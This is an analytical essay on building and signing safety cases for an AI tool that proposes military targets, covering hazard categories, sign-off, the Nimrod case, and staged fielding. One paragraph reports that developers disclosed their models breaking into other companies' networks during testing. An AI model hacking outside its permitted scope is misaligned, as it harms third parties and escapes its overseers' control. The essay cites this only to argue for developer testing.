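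The choice of unit can make a risk look smaller. The same risk is 1 in 10 for the whole period and 1 in 20,000 for each proposal, and a team that wanted a milder label would quote the second figure. The standard rates probability over the life of the system, which supports using the first figure.

For the second hazard, testers could compare 300 database entries with new images. If 15 of the buildings have changed use, about 5% of the database is wrong, and the errors carry over to every tool that relies on it. Even a slow check of this kind would probably have found the school in Minab. The block also helps here, and because it is part of the design, it ranks above a warning label that a hurried reviewer may ignore.

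But the block makes the third hazard worse. A launcher that arrived last night has no confirmed record, so the software may withhold the report that matters most. Reports of imminent attacks therefore need another route, such as a keyword search that sends them straight to an analyst regardless of the model's output. ASEMS tells buyers to ask whether a limit on use creates hazards like this one.

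Two people should sign the safety case. Under American practice, an official at the level of a program executive officer would accept a serious risk like this one for the system as built. The commander of the headquarters should sign for its use, because the commander decides whether reviewers get their thirty minutes and their images, and can stop the work if they don't. Britain already makes one person accountable for buying a system and another for operating it. Neither signatory should work for the supplier. Rules published by ASEMS (2025) allow only Crown servants to hold the British ministry's delegated safety responsibilities for purchases.

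Reviewers of a safety case will need facts that only the developer has, such as the model's known weaknesses. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) argues that governments should require this information in the tender, before developers make choices that are expensive to reverse. It also argues that the contract should give governments the right to repeat the review when the system changes.

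### When reviewers have nothing to check against

With the recent images, the example fits category 3 because the model informs a critical decision, and the images and the block are safeguards that don't depend on the model being right. Nobody can complete the design analysis that this category requires, so the software's contribution to the risk is serious and the required level of sign-off stays the same.

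Category 4 does not fit a list of buildings to bomb, because it is for "safety-related" information, a term that the American standard reserves for marginal and negligible mishaps. A supplier might still prefer category 4 because an officer makes the decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, made a similar point in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

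Without the images and the block, the reviewers still have thirty minutes, but they see only the model's summary and the database it came from, so they cannot tell when the database is wrong. The independent safeguards that justified category 3 are gone. The standard predates systems like this and no category fits exactly, but category 2 comes closest, because a fault in the software will now "allow, or fail to prevent" the mishap. Category 1 is also arguable, since nobody has a means of detecting the fault. Either category requires a code analysis that nobody can perform on a language model, so the risk becomes high and the decision moves up to the acquisition executive.

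Without the block, more wrong proposals also get through. All ten reach the reviewers, and if the reviewers now catch only 10% of them, they miss about nine. A headquarters can therefore make its software more autonomous without changing the model, by cutting the staff who supply the images.

### Two meanings of safety

Heidy Khlaaf and the AI Now Institute argue that AI companies have taken the word "safety" from engineering and weakened its meaning. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) explains that in classical engineering, safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, while security concerns harm that comes from those surroundings. AI companies often use "safety" for a property of the model alone, such as refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent, but a model that always refuses such requests can still put a clinic on a target list.

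The AI Now Institute's paper *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contends that the looser usage pushes aside engineering principles "that would deem many AI systems unsafe and insecure for military use". In a statement from the institute, Khlaaf says "vague claims of capabilities" are replacing them. The institute's *Safety and War* adds that the usual engineering controls are hard to apply because military systems share base models with commercial products, and suppliers disclose little about how they trained those models.

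*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve AI developers' policies on catastrophic risk against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The policies concentrate on a few categories of danger, such as biological and nuclear weapons and offensive hacking. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks not yet identified. SaferAI, the group behind the study, chose the criteria and graded documents rather than conduct, so a company's practices may be better or worse than its score suggests.

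Even a perfect score wouldn't give the headquarters the evidence it needs. A developer often argues that a model can't cause a certain harm because it lacks the ability, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. The headquarters has to show that the model can do its work, for instance that it reads the thirtieth Arabic report as carefully as the first. It can't show this with a weak model, even though the developer could easily make its own argument with one.

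Khlaaf is right about that gap, but the developers' policies still have some value. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing, according to an article relayed by the AI Now Institute. A team listing hazards for a target tool might never think of that one, and developers write policies on hacking partly to anticipate it. Khlaaf replied, about a hack that reached data at the AI company Hugging Face, that "ordinary security engineering would have stopped this", according to a list of press items from the AI Now Institute. She may well be right, but engineers build a safeguard only after somebody has thought of the danger. The buyer therefore needs both the developer's tests for such dangers and a safety case for the mission.

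### Likelihoods that nobody knows

In tests, one in 200 of the sites the model proposed was protected, but a new front or a clever enemy could make that rate ten times higher. The team should redo the calculation with the higher rate. At one in 20, the model would propose 100 protected sites, the block would stop all but ten, and the reviewers would let one through. The risk rating would rise from serious to high. When a plausible error in the estimate would raise the risk level, the official who approves risks at the higher level should sign.

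Some protections don't depend on the estimate. Software with no connection to a weapon cannot fire it, however often the software is wrong. Better records would also help over time. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a draft programme for reporting events in which an AI system "causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm". That wording includes near misses, so the reports could begin to build the kind of failure history for AI that engineers already have for valves.

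### Cases written backwards

A team that knows its commander wants the system can write a fluent argument for a decision already made. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod surveillance aircraft is an example. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who wrote and reviewed the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after decades of flying, and that the work had left more than 40% of the hazards open. The safety case had been signed off even though the danger that killed the crew could have been found.

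The same thing could easily happen with a popular AI tool that has run for a year without a known disaster. One defence is to write down, before the tests begin, which results would lead to rejection, such as reviewers catching fewer than 80% of planted clinics. Another is to pay someone outside the command to write up the doubts about the case, on a contract that doesn't depend on the outcome. ASEMS also warns against rushing to set the limits on a system's use to meet a project milestone.

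The reviewers of a safety case also need to be tested. An inspector could give them a copy with five deliberate flaws, such as test results from data the developer had already used for training, or two images described as independent that came from the same satellite pass. Reviewers who find only one of the five are probably approving the document because of its length.

### Treating delay as a hazard

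All this takes months and needs people who know both weapons and software. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a briefing on Army work, reports that the Army lacks detailed guidance and has lost institutional knowledge. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy treats delay as the greater risk. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that the strategy casts suspicion on the idea of responsible AI and promises "Hard-Nosed Realism" instead.

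The strategy could be right in a particular case, because waiting can also lead to deaths. "Delay is riskier" is a claim about likelihood and severity, so the team can add delay to its list of hazards, rate it and ask for evidence. In the example, suppose analysts miss 6% of warnings alone and 3% with the model's help. At 100 warnings a month, each month of delay means three more missed warnings. That is a strong reason to let the model flag warnings soon, but not to hurry the target proposals, which are a separate function with a separate danger.

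Staged approval makes use of this difference. MIL-STD-882E already allows for it through "event risk", a separate assessment for each test, demonstration or fielding. ASEMS likewise lets a project go ahead with incomplete information if somebody sets limits on use and works out how to enforce them. The headquarters could move through four stages:

1. The model runs beside the analysts for a month, and nobody acts on its output.
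2. It flags warnings to analysts, who still read the original reports.
3. It proposes isolated military sites, with the full thirty-minute review.
4. It proposes buildings near homes, schools or hospitals.

The first stage costs little and produces hundreds of real comparisons between the model and the analysts. The software can enforce the third stage's limit by rejecting any proposal within, say, 500 metres of a home, which is more reliable than instructing staff to be careful.

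Success at one stage can mislead people about the next. Even if the software has correctly proposed a thousand radar stations in the desert, that is very little evidence of how it will handle a school inside the wall of a military compound, so the fourth stage needs its own tests. There is also pressure to continue, because by then staff depend on the tool and someone has promised results. Each approval should therefore have an end date. If nobody has approved the next stage or renewed the current one by that date, the software should return to the previous stage.
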